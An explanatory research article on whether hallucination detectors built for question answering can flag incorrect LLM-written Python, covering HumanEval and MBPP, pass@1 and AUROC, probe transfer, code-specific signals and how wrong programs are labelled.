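# Detecting incorrect code from language models with detectors built for question answering

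## Hallucination detectors, HumanEval and MBPP

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often produce plausible but wrong output, which researchers call a hallucination. A hallucination detector scores each output for how likely it is to be wrong, so that a person can check the most suspicious ones first. Most detectors came out of work on factual questions, and some usually give false answers to trivia questions higher scores than true ones. But language models also write a great deal of code, and a function can look fine and still return the wrong number. This raises the question of whether a detector that works on trivia can also be trusted to flag a wrong Python function.

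Running code against tests often makes a detector unnecessary. But Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, who studied detectors on more than 1,700 programming problems in *Functional Entropy* (2026), point out that trustworthy tests are not always available and that automatically generated ones may miss the failure that matters. They also have in mind coding agents and database tools that execute generated code with little or no human review, where a warning before execution would be useful. Benchmarks do have tests, which make it possible to evaluate a detector. The detector scores the programs without the tests, and the tests are then used to identify which programs were wrong.

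### Where the detectors come from

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) give a formal version in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*. The detector computes a confidence score $\hat{s}(y)$ between 0 and 1 for an output $y$, and flags $y$ if $\hat{s}(y) < \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold the user picks. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, reverses the scale, so a higher score means a higher risk. The choice makes no substantive difference, but anyone who mixes code from two projects can easily end up with a detector that flags low-risk outputs instead of high-risk ones.

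Bouchard and Chauhan tested their detectors on question answering, as did most of the field. Three datasets are especially common. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions with short answers. TruthfulQA contains questions that can lead a model to repeat a common human falsehood. SQuAD contains questions about given passages, and its second version adds questions that the passages cannot answer. Li and colleagues list the datasets on which the inventors of each method first tried it. Of the 16 methods, only the one that asks a model to grade its own answer is listed with coding tasks. One of the others was first tried on true and false statements about cities, animals and chemical elements.

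Convenience explains much of this. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict whether it could answer a question. They trained it only on trivia because TriviaQA has a large training set. They sampled 30 answers to each question and marked them by comparing strings, so nobody had to read the answers. This method doesn't work for Python, since two correct programs may have hardly a line in common.

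### What a detector needs to see

Some commercial services return only text. With these, a detector can prompt the model to state its confidence, a method called verbalized confidence. It can also use sample consistency, which measures how much several outputs for the same prompt agree.

Other services also return token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each candidate token. A token-probability score is any number computed from those probabilities for a single output. A familiar example is perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens in its own text. P(True) asks the model whether its own output is correct and uses the probability of the answer "True" as the score. Semantic entropy combines probabilities with sampling. It groups sampled outputs by meaning and measures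 how widely they spread over the groups.

Researchers who have the model's weights can also read its hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from those vectors whether an output is correct. Unlike the other methods above, it needs example outputs already labelled correct or incorrect.

The names for these levels of access vary between papers, so a claim that white-box detectors beat black-box ones can mean different things in each. Li and colleagues call text-only methods black-box, token-probability methods gray-box and hidden-state methods white-box. Bouchard and Chauhan use "white-box" for token probabilities. Li and colleagues classify semantic entropy as gray-box, while Bouchard and Chauhan use a version that only counts how many outputs fall in each group and classify it as black-box.

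### HumanEval and MBPP

Two collections of short Python problems carry much of the research on wrong code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval together with Codex, a language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. HumanEval has 164 problems. The researchers wrote them by hand, because GitHub already holds solutions to many published problems and Codex might have seen them. The prompt is the opening of a function: its name and inputs, then a docstring, which is a description in plain English. One prompt, slightly shortened, looks like this:

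```python
def solution(lst):
    """Return the sum of the odd elements in even positions.
    solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) => 12
    solution([30, 13, 24, 321]) => 0
    """
```

The model has to write the rest. Python counts positions from zero, so the numbers in even positions in the first list include 5 and 7, which add up to 12. A program that counted from one would look almost the same but return 1. Each problem comes with unit tests, 7.7 on average, to catch such errors. The tests call the finished function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A single attempt at this problem by the largest Codex model passed with a probability of 0.17.

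MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, is larger and rougher. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, had crowdworkers at Google write 974 tasks that an entry-level programmer should be able to solve. Each task has a description, usually one sentence long, a reference solution and three tests. The median solution is five lines long. In a sample of 100 tasks, 58 were mathematical and 43 involved lists (a task could count under both). A typical prompt, again shortened:

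```python
# Check if a number is one less than twice its reverse.
# The code should pass these tests:
assert check(70) == False
assert check(23) == False
assert check(73) == True
```

The reverse of 73 is 37, and twice 37 is 74, so the last line holds. An `assert` line stops the program with an error if its condition is false.

MBPP prompts include the three tests used to check the model's program. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a thesis on program repair, emphasizes this because other popular collections hide their tests. HumanEval prompts generally include a few worked examples too, but their number and format vary. When the tests are visible, a model can write a program that passes them but is otherwise wrong. Austin and colleagues looked for such programs and found some, though most solutions that passed the visible tests also passed further tests that the model had not seen.

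Some of MBPP's crowdsourced questions are poorly written. One asks for the number of squares in a rectangle and gives no further detail. Austin and colleagues reviewed part of the collection by hand and produced 426 cleaned-up tasks. On 100 tasks that appear in both versions, the share their model solved rose from 63% to 79% after the clean-up. So a fair number of "wrong" MBPP programs came from ambiguous questions, and the evaluation penalizes a detector for giving these programs low risk scores.

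MBPP is also a small dataset for training probes. Its standard split reserves 10 tasks for prompt examples, 374 for training, 90 for validation and 500 for testing. HumanEval has no training split, so researchers who want to train a probe on it must set aside some of its 164 problems.

### How often the model is right: pass@1

Pass@1 is the chance that a single program from the model passes all the tests, averaged over the problems. It is the simplest case of a family of measures. For pass@$k$, Chen and colleagues draw $n$ programs per problem, count the number $c$ that pass, and compute the chance that a random batch of $k$ programs contains at least one success:

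$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that all $k$ programs in the batch are among the $n-c$ that failed. With $k=1$, the bracketed expression simplifies to $c/n$. They used $n=200$, so a problem on which 34 programs passed would contribute 34/200, or 0.17.

Codex had a pass@1 of 28.8% on HumanEval. The best-known figure in the MBPP paper, 59.6%, is the share of problems for which at least one of 80 attempts passed, which is an easier standard than pass@1.

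For detection, the useful figure is one minus pass@1, the share of a model's programs that are wrong. This base rate varies a lot. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 problems from programming contests and practice sites, Bouchard and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 0.91 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini. A detector therefore has 9 wrong programs in a hundred to find for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 49 for GPT-4o-mini, and pass@1 doesn't identify which ones they are.

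### How well the detector ranks: AUROC

The standard measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose a detector has scored five programs:

| Program | Passes its tests | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.9 |
| B | no | 0.4 |
| C | yes | 0.6 |
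| D | yes | 0.3 |
| E | yes | 0.2 |

Two wrong programs and three correct ones make six pairs. A has a higher score than C, D and E, which is three pairs in the right order. B has a higher score than D and E but a lower one than C, which adds two. Five pairs out of six are in order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of wrong programs the detector catches against the share of correct programs it flags by mistake, as the threshold goes from strict to lax. The area under it is also 5/6. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing every score by ten would change nothing, and AUROC can be used to compare methods that score on different scales. For the same reason, even a good AUROC does not give the user a threshold. At 0.5, the detector in the table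 flags A and C, one of which is correct, and misses B, which is wrong.

AUROC estimates are imprecise when the test set has few programs. Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing, which is 33 programs for HumanEval. For perplexity on programs from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, they report an AUROC of 0.53 with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.77, so the detector could be useful or worse than chance. On TriviaQA, with 1,964 test answers, the interval for the same method runs from 0.81 to 0.85.

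Li and colleagues use the test set to choose the direction of each score, and their result tables show no AUROC below 0.5. If a method ranks backwards on a dataset, they apparently reverse its ranking and report the better number. A method that guesses at random will therefore tend to score slightly above 0.5, and the excess may be larger on a set of only 33 programs. A HumanEval score of 0.55 from this benchmark is thus very weak evidence that a detector works.

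### Two meanings of transfer

When people say that a detector "transfers" to code, they can mean one of two things. The weaker claim, method transfer, is that a method devised for question answering also works on programs once it is recomputed or refitted on them. The stronger claim, trained-detector transfer, is that a detector already fitted on question answering works on programs without any changes. For example, a detector fitted on TriviaQA would rank incorrect Python functions above correct ones.

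Li and colleagues test method transfer. They refit every probe on each dataset, using 60% of the examples for training. If a type of probe does well on both TriviaQA and MBPP, the results come from separately trained probes with the same design. Bouchard and colleagues also test method transfer, computing their scores afresh on code. Neither study tests whether a probe trained on trivia can detect incorrect code.

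*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of selected neurons in one domain of knowledge and tested them on others. The average AUROC was 0.783 within the original domain and 0.563 outside it. The paper notes that current practice implicitly assumes a method developed on convenient benchmarks will apply broadly. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear probes generally fail on tasks they weren't trained on, although they transfer better between some pairs of tasks than others. A probe trained on trivia will therefore probably work poorly on code if it is used unchanged.

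Fewer direct tests of transfer involve code, and they vary widely in how much the training and test data differ. *CodeTD* (2026) trains a detector on HumanEval and tests it on MBPP, and vice versa. Both benchmarks are sets of Python exercises, so success there does little to show that a detector trained on trivia would work on code. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) transfers probes between two other coding benchmarks and finds that they still perform well above chance. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trains its detector only on mathematics, then tests it on code. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) trains a probe on code and tests whether it can detect false statements in ordinary language.

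The model often changes along with the task, since a team may answer questions with one model and write code with another. A probe reads the hidden states of one particular model. *CHORD* (2026) includes a small pilot with three models of about 8 billion parameters. Their hidden-state vectors have the same length, so a probe built for one can run on the others. Three kinds of trained detector worked well on the model used to train them but were nearly random on the other two.

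The distinction matters much less for methods with nothing to train. A user can compute perplexity on a Python function exactly as on a trivia answer, and only the threshold may fail to carry over. For a probe, method transfer requires someone to label programs first. *CodeTD* gives an idea of how much the amount of labeled data matters. On HumanEval programs from the code model StarCoder2-7B, its detector scored 71.0 out of 100 when trained on a tenth of the available problems and 82.5 when trained on all of them.

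## How a wrong program differs from a wrong fact

Correct answers to a trivia question are usually short and look similar. Several things change for a detector when the answer is a program.

A small task shows most of the changes: sum the even numbers up to and including n, where n is zero or a positive whole number. A language model might write any of these four programs:

```python
def loop(n):                     # correct
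    total = 0
    for i in range(2, n + 1, 2):
        total += i
    return total

def closed_form(n):              # correct
    return (n//2) * (n//2 + 1)

def short_range(n):              # wrong for even n
    return sum(range(0, n, 2))

def first_n(n):                  # solves a different task
    return n * (n + 1)
```

The first program adds 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the second uses a formula. The operator `//` divides and drops the remainder, so `n//2` counts the even numbers from 2 to n. If that count is k, the sum 2 + 4 + … + 2k is twice 1 + 2 + … + k, so it equals k(k + 1).

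The other two are wrong in different ways. Python's `range` stops before its end value, so `short_range` leaves out n itself and gives the wrong answer whenever n is even and not zero. `first_n` correctly computes the sum of the first n even numbers, but the task was to compute something else.

| n | `loop` | `closed_form` | `short_range` | `first_n` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
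| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 42 |
| 7 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 56 |

### Many correct texts, one correct behaviour

`loop` and `closed_form` return the same output for every input but share almost no tokens except `def` and `return`. `short_range` would be correct if `n` were replaced with `n + 1`. A detector that groups programs by how similar they look would therefore separate the two correct programs and group `short_range` with its corrected version.

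Correct programs can differ in structure as well as in text. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026), by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Cambridge, considers comparing syntax trees, the nested structures that a parser extracts from code. It rejects the idea because a loop and an equivalent one-line list expression have different trees, so the comparison would treat correct programs as conflicting answers.

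Correct programs for the same task behave the same way, at least when the task has only one right output for each input. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) explicitly requires such tasks and excludes open-ended problems with several functionally different solutions. The even-numbers task meets this condition, but a request for an attractive chart would not.

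### A few uncertain tokens among many certain ones

The grammar of the language fixes much of a program. After `def loop(n)`, the next token is almost certainly a colon, whether or not the function is correct. Models seldom make syntax errors. *CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an average syntax-error rate of only 0.0020 in 105,958 generated programs. Correctness depends on a few other places, such as the point in `short_range` where the model wrote a comma instead of `+ 1`.

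*Code Is More Than Text* calls this token fragility: one wrong token can break the whole program. It is a problem for any score that averages over the tokens. The paper works with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidates for the next token. At position $t$ it is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. If the model is certain, $H_t$ is 0. If it is split evenly between two tokens, $H_t$ is about 0.69.

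Suppose a 30-token program has one such even split and an entropy of 0.02 at every other token. Its average entropy is 0.04. For a 60-token program that also has one even split, the average drops to 0.03, which is hard to tell from the 0.02 of a program with no split. The paper's remedy is to average only the five highest entropies, which gives 0.15 for both programs.

The remedy helps, though less than the theory might suggest. The paper tested it on programs from five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, using HumanEval, MBPP and two sets of problems from APPS, a collection drawn from competitive-programming sites. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.56, the single highest entropy 0.58 and the top five 0.66. If correctness depended on one uncertain token, the single highest entropy should have done better. A likely reason it didn't is that many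 uncertain tokens don't affect correctness. A model that gives similar probabilities to starting a loop and writing the formula has high entropy at that point, but both choices lead to a correct program.

Like a program, a trivia answer can become wrong when one word changes, such as "Paris" to "Lyon". But averaging over tokens does little harm there, because nearly every token in a one-word answer matters. The paper's contrast with code fits long prose better, since a reader can often recover the meaning despite a wrong word.

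Generated programs often contain ordinary language in their comments. On programs from Qwen3-14B, the top-five score reached an AUROC of 0.716 when computed from code tokens alone and 0.375 from comment tokens alone, so programs with more uncertain comments were more often correct. Even so, using all tokens gave 0.728, slightly better than using code tokens alone.

### The plan and its implementation

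The plan behind `short_range`, to add up the even numbers, is sound, but the code implements it incorrectly. In `first_n` the plan itself is wrong, and the code carries it out without error. *Code Is More Than Text* calls this separation between plan and implementation the intent-code gap.

A detector can easily miss a program that correctly solves the wrong task. If a model interprets the task as finding the sum of the first n even numbers, `n * (n + 1)` is the obvious thing to write, and its tokens may all have high probability even if the model was uncertain about what the task meant.

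The paper tries to measure that uncertainty by asking the model for ten plans in plain English, each with 6 to 10 numbered steps and no programming constructs. It then scores how much the plans' wording overlaps, step by step, and treats low overlap as a warning. The model writes the plans directly from the task description because a summary of a wrong program can look plausible. For example, someone might well summarize `short_range` as "add the even numbers up to n".

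An experiment on MBPP suggests that most of the difficulty of writing a program is in planning it. The researchers had a model turn reference solutions into plans and gave these to Qwen3-14B, which then solved 98% of 100 tasks, compared with 54% on the benchmark without the plans. The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of planning, because a plan taken from the reference solution also clears up ambiguous wording, which is common in MBPP, and may give away details of the code.

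Agreement between plans also has weaknesses as a detector. Two correct plans might disagree because one describes a loop and the other the formula. And because each task gets a single score, all four programs above would receive the same one.

### Programs can be run

We can test a Python function by calling it with n = 6 and checking whether the result is 12, but we can't execute the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The underlying difference, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), is that ordinary language is meant for people to interpret, while a programming language must also have a meaning that a machine can parse and execute without ambiguity.

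In *Code Is More Than Text*, the model writes ten test cases for each task so that the detector doesn't need the benchmark's own tests. The detector runs the program on the model's tests and uses the share that fail as its risk score. A crash or a timeout counts as a failure.

Tests that the model writes itself can be wrong or too easy. If they all use odd values of n, `short_range` passes. If the model misinterprets the task as being about the first n even numbers, its tests may also expect 42 for n = 6, in which case `first_n` passes and a correct program fails. The method also needs a safe environment to run the code in, with the files and libraries the code requires.

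### How much the code-specific signals add

The paper combines its three signals: top-five entropy, plan agreement and self-written tests. It ranks all the programs under evaluation by each signal, then adds the ranks using weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A user with a single program would need other programs to rank it against. The combination has an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the strongest baseline taken from work on ordinary language.

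That baseline figure is the average of the best method for each model, chosen after seeing the results. The best single method, which samples ten programs and measures how similar they look, averages 0.680. The per-model results give these averages:

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | All four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.555 | 0.545 | 0.563 |
| Similarity of sampled programs | 0.634 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
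| Top-five token entropy | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.655 |
| Agreement between plans | 0.707 | 0.639 | 0.674 |
| Self-written tests | 0.798 | 0.738 | 0.752 |
| Combination of the last three | 0.812 | 0.750 | 0.776 |

Most of the gain comes from running the programs. Self-written tests alone reach 0.752, while the other two signals, plans and entropy, average below 0.696. On MBPP programs from Qwen3-Coder-30B, removing the tests from the combination lowered AUROC by 13.1 points out of 100, while removing the plans lowered it by 0.9 and removing the entropy by 0.2. The tests were also fairly fast. On HumanEval with Qwen3-14B, they took about 3 seconds per problem, while sampling and comparing programs took 7.

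The paper's tables contain exceptions to its claim that the combination is the best or tied for best on every model and benchmark. For HumanEval programs from DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the tests alone scored 0.861 and the combination 0.842. Differences of this size mean little on HumanEval, where there can be few wrong programs to detect. Qwen3-Coder-30B, for example, solved 94.5% of the problems, which leaves nine wrong programs.

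These results are mildly encouraging for someone who already has a detector built for question answering. Comparing sampled answers still detects errors better than chance when the answers are programs, even with a crude measure of similarity, but the signal that helped most has no counterpart in question answering.

### Kinds of wrong program

A single AUROC can hide that a detector finds some kinds of error and misses others. Tian and colleagues classify errors by what happens when the code runs. They ran programs that 17 models wrote for APPS problems, collected the failure patterns that recurred across models, and sorted them into four types with two subtypes each.

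| Type | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Mapping | Operations on the wrong type of data, such as adding a number to text; access to a list position or dictionary key that doesn't exist |
| Naming | Undefined variables or properties; imports of modules that don't exist |
| Resource | Running out of memory or exceeding the allowed depth of nested calls; numerical overflow or loops that end in the wrong place |
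| Logic | Code that runs but gives the wrong result; output that collapses into repetition or nonsense |

`short_range` and `first_n` both run without crashing but return the wrong number, so both have logic errors. The taxonomy doesn't record that one comes from a slip and the other from a misunderstanding.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, classify hallucinated code by whether it conflicts with the task, with other parts of the same code, or with knowledge about the world, including how a library works. They and a team of annotators read 3,120 programs from five models and found 1,212 hallucinated passages. About 40% conflicted with the task, 26% with the surrounding code and 35% with outside knowledge.

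Here `first_n` clearly conflicts with the task. `short_range` is harder to classify. It leaves out a number that the task explicitly includes, which looks like the same kind of conflict, but the cause might be a false belief about `range` or a reasoning error. Liu and colleagues face a similar problem with a HumanEval program for XOR, which should give 1 only when two bits differ. The program also gives 1 when both are 0. They attribute the mistake to missing knowledge of computer theory but concede that it could be a reasoning error.

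### What HumanEval and MBPP barely test

The sample includes 820 HumanEval programs, and the rest come from CoderEval, a benchmark built from functions in real Python and Java projects. Conflicts with the task were common in both. Most mathematical and scientific errors occurred on HumanEval, where the problems tend to involve mathematics and algorithms. Undefined variables and errors involving libraries or the surrounding project came mostly from CoderEval.

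A HumanEval solution needs only Python's built-in functions and standard library, so a model has few occasions to invent a package. Liu and colleagues did not study MBPP, but its short functions, many of them about arithmetic or lists, should produce a similar mix of errors. Both benchmarks therefore mainly test whether a detector can find wrong logic.

Invented names are a separate kind of error. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *DELULU*, give the example of `df.remove_nulls()`, a call that looks natural in code using the data library pandas but crashes because the method doesn't exist. They warn that a model can pass a HumanEval-based completion benchmark and still invent imports and methods in real projects. Their benchmark, which excludes logic errors by design, has 1,951 pairs of completions in seven programming languages. In each pair, one completion works and the other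 contains a single invented method, parameter, variable or import that causes an error at run time.

The researchers also asked eight commercial models to review the completions. The strongest accepted the working version and rejected the faulty one in 92.1% of pairs, but in only 83.4% of the pairs about imports. The weakest did so in 52.3% of pairs overall. These pairs are harder than ordinary code because the researchers kept the ones that had fooled other models.

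One guess is that invented names may be the code error closest to a false fact, since the model has to recall whether something exists. If so, a detector built for trivia questions could do better on them than on wrong logic, and results on HumanEval and MBPP would provide little evidence of that difference.

HumanEval and MBPP supply plenty of plausible wrong programs, though not of every kind. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) therefore seem to go too far when they say in their survey, *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, that general benchmarks like these are not useful for detecting hallucinations, partly because simple tests check only some of a program's behaviour. Researchers can add missing kinds of wrong program by inserting faults. Lee and colleagues describe CodeMirage, a dataset for which researchers had GPT-3.5 write faulty solutions to HumanEval and MBPP problems. But a model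 told to make a mistake may not show the same uncertainty as one that makes it unprompted, so such programs are a doubtful test for detectors based on token probabilities.

### Is every wrong program a hallucination?

Researchers use the word "hallucination" in conflicting ways. Tian and colleagues apply it to any plausible-looking program that fails to run as expected or meet its requirements. They reason that code exists to solve problems and has value only if it runs and passes its tests. Lee and colleagues use the word even more broadly, to include syntax errors, security weaknesses and even superfluous code. By their definition, a function that returns the right sum for every n could count as hallucinated because it contains a useless line.

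Liu and colleagues argue that some earlier definitions of hallucination are too general. They define it as an obvious conflict with the task, the surrounding code or outside knowledge. They also count useless lines, but not syntax errors or reasoning errors. They give two wrong programs for a HumanEval problem about a number sequence. One is a hallucination because it sets the value at position 1 to 1, while the task states that it is 3. The other uses the right starting values but tries to read a later element before computing it. They call this a reasoning error because the code is consistent with what the task says.

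Errors and hallucinations often occur separately. Of the 3,120 programs, 1,962 contained errors, and the annotators found no hallucination in 899 of those. Another 71 programs contained a hallucination but no error. A remedy for one may not help the other. When Liu and colleagues asked a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, to restate each HumanEval task before writing code, hallucinated programs in a sample of 115 fell from 30 to 16. The model's pass@1 also fell, from 61.6% to 54.3%, so counting failed tests alone would not have revealed the improvement.

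Gao and colleagues also distinguish hallucinations from mistakes. They count typing `pritn` for `print` as a mistake, and calling a function that the library never had as a hallucination. They add that models often hallucinate with high confidence. This is plausible, but including high confidence in the definition would be awkward for detection research, because a detector that looks for low confidence would then miss hallucinations almost by definition.

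The narrow definition is useful for finding out why models fail, but it takes a lot of work to apply. The annotation by Liu and colleagues took about 300 hours. Annotators must also judge whether the model forgot something or reasoned badly, which they often can't tell from the finished code. Someone deciding whether to run a function has less need of that distinction, since `short_range` returns the wrong sum for n = 6 whatever the cause.

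Most detection studies therefore try to detect functional incorrectness, as *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* does for programs with valid syntax. Both `first_n` and `short_range` count as wrong if they fail the benchmark's tests, but `short_range` can fail only if at least one test uses a positive even n.

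## Deciding which programs count as wrong

To compute a detector's AUROC, researchers compare its scores with a list of which programs are wrong. They can make that list by running the benchmark's tests, running a larger set of tests, asking a language model to compare each program with a reference solution, or marking individual faulty lines. These methods disagree about some programs, so the same detector can get a different AUROC depending on the method used.

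### Running the benchmark's tests

Usually, a script extracts the code from the model's reply, adds the tests and runs everything in an isolated environment with a time limit. A program counts as correct if it passes every test and as wrong otherwise, whether it crashed, ran too long or returned the wrong value. Style doesn't affect the result. With tests at n = 0, 5 and 6, `loop` and `closed_form` from the previous section both pass, while `short_range` fails at n = 6.

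Tian and colleagues run the test cases one at a time and record what the program returned for each, rather than only whether it passed. In one of their examples, the task is to simulate a battle on a grid. One program crashes because it uses a variable `N` that it never defined. Another stops with a syntax error because the model kept writing nearly identical helper functions until it reached the limit on output length. Both programs are wrong, but length alone is enough to flag the second, so a detector tested on many programs like it would look better than it is.

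Tests can also miss errors. A program that gives the wrong output on a share $f$ of all inputs passes $m$ tests with randomly chosen inputs with probability $(1-f)^m$. `short_range` is wrong on about half of all inputs, so it would pass three tests, the number MBPP provides, about one time in eight. A program that is wrong on one input in a hundred would pass three tests 97% of the time and eight tests, roughly HumanEval's average, 92% of the time. People who write tests usually catch more errors than this because they pick awkward inputs on purpose, but a few tests can still miss a rare failure.

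### Adding more tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which adds tests to existing coding benchmarks. EvalPlus has a language model propose new inputs for each problem, makes many variations of them, and runs a reference solution to get the expected outputs. HumanEval+, made this way, has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. MBPP+ does the same for part of MBPP.

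The version of GPT-4 tested solved 145 of the 164 HumanEval problems with the original tests, but only 125 with the extended tests. So 20 of the 145 programs that passed the original tests, or 14%, were wrong. That version is long out of date and the share will differ for newer models, but the original tests are still as weak. A study that relies on them will penalize a detector for correctly giving a high risk score to a wrong program that passes them.

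More tests don't help if the reference solution is wrong, because the expected outputs come from it. The EvalPlus paper reports defects in the reference solutions of 18 HumanEval problems. Extra tests also don't help when the task is ambiguous.

### Asking a language model to compare programs

A benchmark that covers many kinds of task may use a language model to label every answer, because trivia answers can't be checked by running them. Li and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to label the answers in all 17 of their datasets, including HumanEval and MBPP.

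Their prompt describes GPT-4o-mini as an expert fact-checker and gives it the question, any context, the answer to be judged, a list of "Acceptable Truths" and, where the dataset has them, a list of known wrong answers called "Known Traps". GPT-4o-mini must write a one-sentence justification and label the answer as correct, hallucination or abstention. None of the prompt's three worked examples involves code. They are about who wrote *Hamlet*, the richest person who didn't finish high school, and the core temperature of a distant planet.

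For a programming task, the acceptable truths are reference solutions. The context can include tests, which the judge may be able to read, but the procedure Li and colleagues describe does not include running them.

The judge has to decide whether the answer "aligns with" an acceptable truth. This is easy for a short answer such as "Shakespeare", but with programs the judge has to work out whether two functions behave the same way. Suppose the reference solution is `loop` and the model wrote `closed_form`. To accept `closed_form`, the judge has to recognize that the formula gives the same sum as the loop. If it checks whether the code looks similar, it will mark a correct program as a hallucination.

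A judge could also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong program. If the reference solution is `return sum(range(0, n + 1, 2))`, then `short_range` differs from it only by a missing `+ 1`, which the judge could easily overlook. The prompt's rule for hallucinations doesn't help much, because it covers answers that match a known trap or introduce "fabricated facts", and a missing `+ 1` isn't really a fabricated fact.

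Li and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers missing from the references may be hard to label, and they describe their labels as scalable rather than certified by humans. The problem is worse for code than for trivia, because a dataset can list most of the ways to write a person's name but not every correct program.

The published scores give a rough idea of how many programs the judge rejected. AUROC is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect program that the detector ranks correctly, with a tie counted as half a pair, so its possible values depend on how many programs carry each label. For Llama-3.3-70B on HumanEval, 16 of the 17 reported scores match, after rounding, a whole or half number of pairs out of 260. For example, 0.5077 is 132/260. With 33 test programs, the only split that fits is 13 programs with one label and 20 with the other, since 13 × 20 = 260.

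The judge marked at least 13 of the 33 programs, or 39%, as wrong. Meta, the model's developer, reports a pass@1 of about 88% on HumanEval, which would mean about four wrong programs in 33. Different prompts or settings could explain part of the gap, but the judge probably rejected several correct programs.

*CHORD* uses a larger judge, GPT-4o, with the same three labels and kinds of information. It relies on a language model because measures of word overlap often reject correct answers that use different words. *CHORD* counts abstentions as truthful, whereas Li and colleagues leave them out.

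This will seldom matter for code, but a model given MBPP's vague question about squares in a rectangle might reply that it can't tell what the task means and write no function. That reply would fail the tests, but Li and colleagues would exclude it from their evaluation, and *CHORD* would count it as truthful. The same detector can therefore get different MBPP scores on the two benchmarks, even for the same replies.

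### Marking tokens and lines

In 2024, Jiang, Li and colleagues released Collu-Bench, a dataset that locates the error in each wrong program, which a label for the whole program doesn't do. It pairs wrong programs with correct ones for problems from HumanEval, MBPP and three collections of bugs to repair. For each wrong program, it marks the token where the hallucination starts and everything after it as hallucinated.

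In `short_range`, the first wrong token is the comma after `n`. Under this scheme, the `2` and the closing brackets also count as hallucinated, although the corrected program needs them. In a longer function, one wrong line near the top would make all the correct lines below it count as hallucinated.

Andriushchenko, Garaev and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection in Automatic Code Generation*, criticize this labelling as too uninformative for debugging. They start from the programs in Collu-Bench but label them line by line, which they consider closer to how developers work. Their method uses `diff`, a standard tool that lists the lines to delete and insert to turn one text into another:

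1. Split the generated program and the correct one into lines, and run `diff` on them.
2. Mark every generated line that `diff` would delete as hallucinated.
3. Where `diff` would only insert lines, mark the generated line that comes right after the gap.
4. Treat all other lines as correct.

The third step handles programs that are wrong because they leave something out. If a model omits a check for an empty list, there is no faulty line to label, so the label goes to the line after the place where the check belongs. When `diff` shows that a line was replaced, only the deleted line gets the label.

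The method marked 1,349 of the 6,893 lines of code from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, or 20%. This count includes repairs to Java programs, and the share was 16% for the Python problems alone.

`diff` can mark correct code as wrong because it compares text. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of a function that adds up the cubes of the first n even numbers. The generated program uses `sum` for its running total where the reference uses `num`, and it has `n+1` without spaces. The two programs do the same thing, but every line after the first differs, so `diff` would treat all of those lines as wrong.

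The researchers labelled the test portion of this dataset by hand to see how often this happens. They considered 262 of its 1,359 lines faulty. `diff` had marked 275 lines, including about 79 good ones, and had missed about 66 faulty ones. Its precision, the share of marked lines that were faulty, was 0.715. Its recall, the share of faulty lines that it marked, was 0.749.

GPT-5.2 also labeled the lines, with a precision of 0.976 and a recall of 0.928. This contradicts the claim in the paper's main text that `diff` is both more effective and cheaper than a language model. It also suggests that not every language-model judge shares the fact-checking prompt's problem, since a newer model that looks at individual lines can apparently come quite close to human labels.

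Even a good line label can leave out part of what is wrong. One of their examples asks for the N largest products of numbers from two lists. The wrong program contains these lines:

```python
for i in range(N):
    res.append(max(nums1[i] * nums2[i]))
```

The researchers mark both lines, because the program multiplies numbers in the same position and ignores all other combinations. The second line also crashes, because Python's `max` can't take a single number. Someone who ran the program would find the crash immediately but might not notice the bad plan.

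Labeling lines this way also requires a program that is already known to be wrong. If we compared `closed_form`, which is correct, with `loop`, `diff` would mark the only line of working code in `closed_form`. The method can help locate an error after a test has failed, but it can't replace the test.

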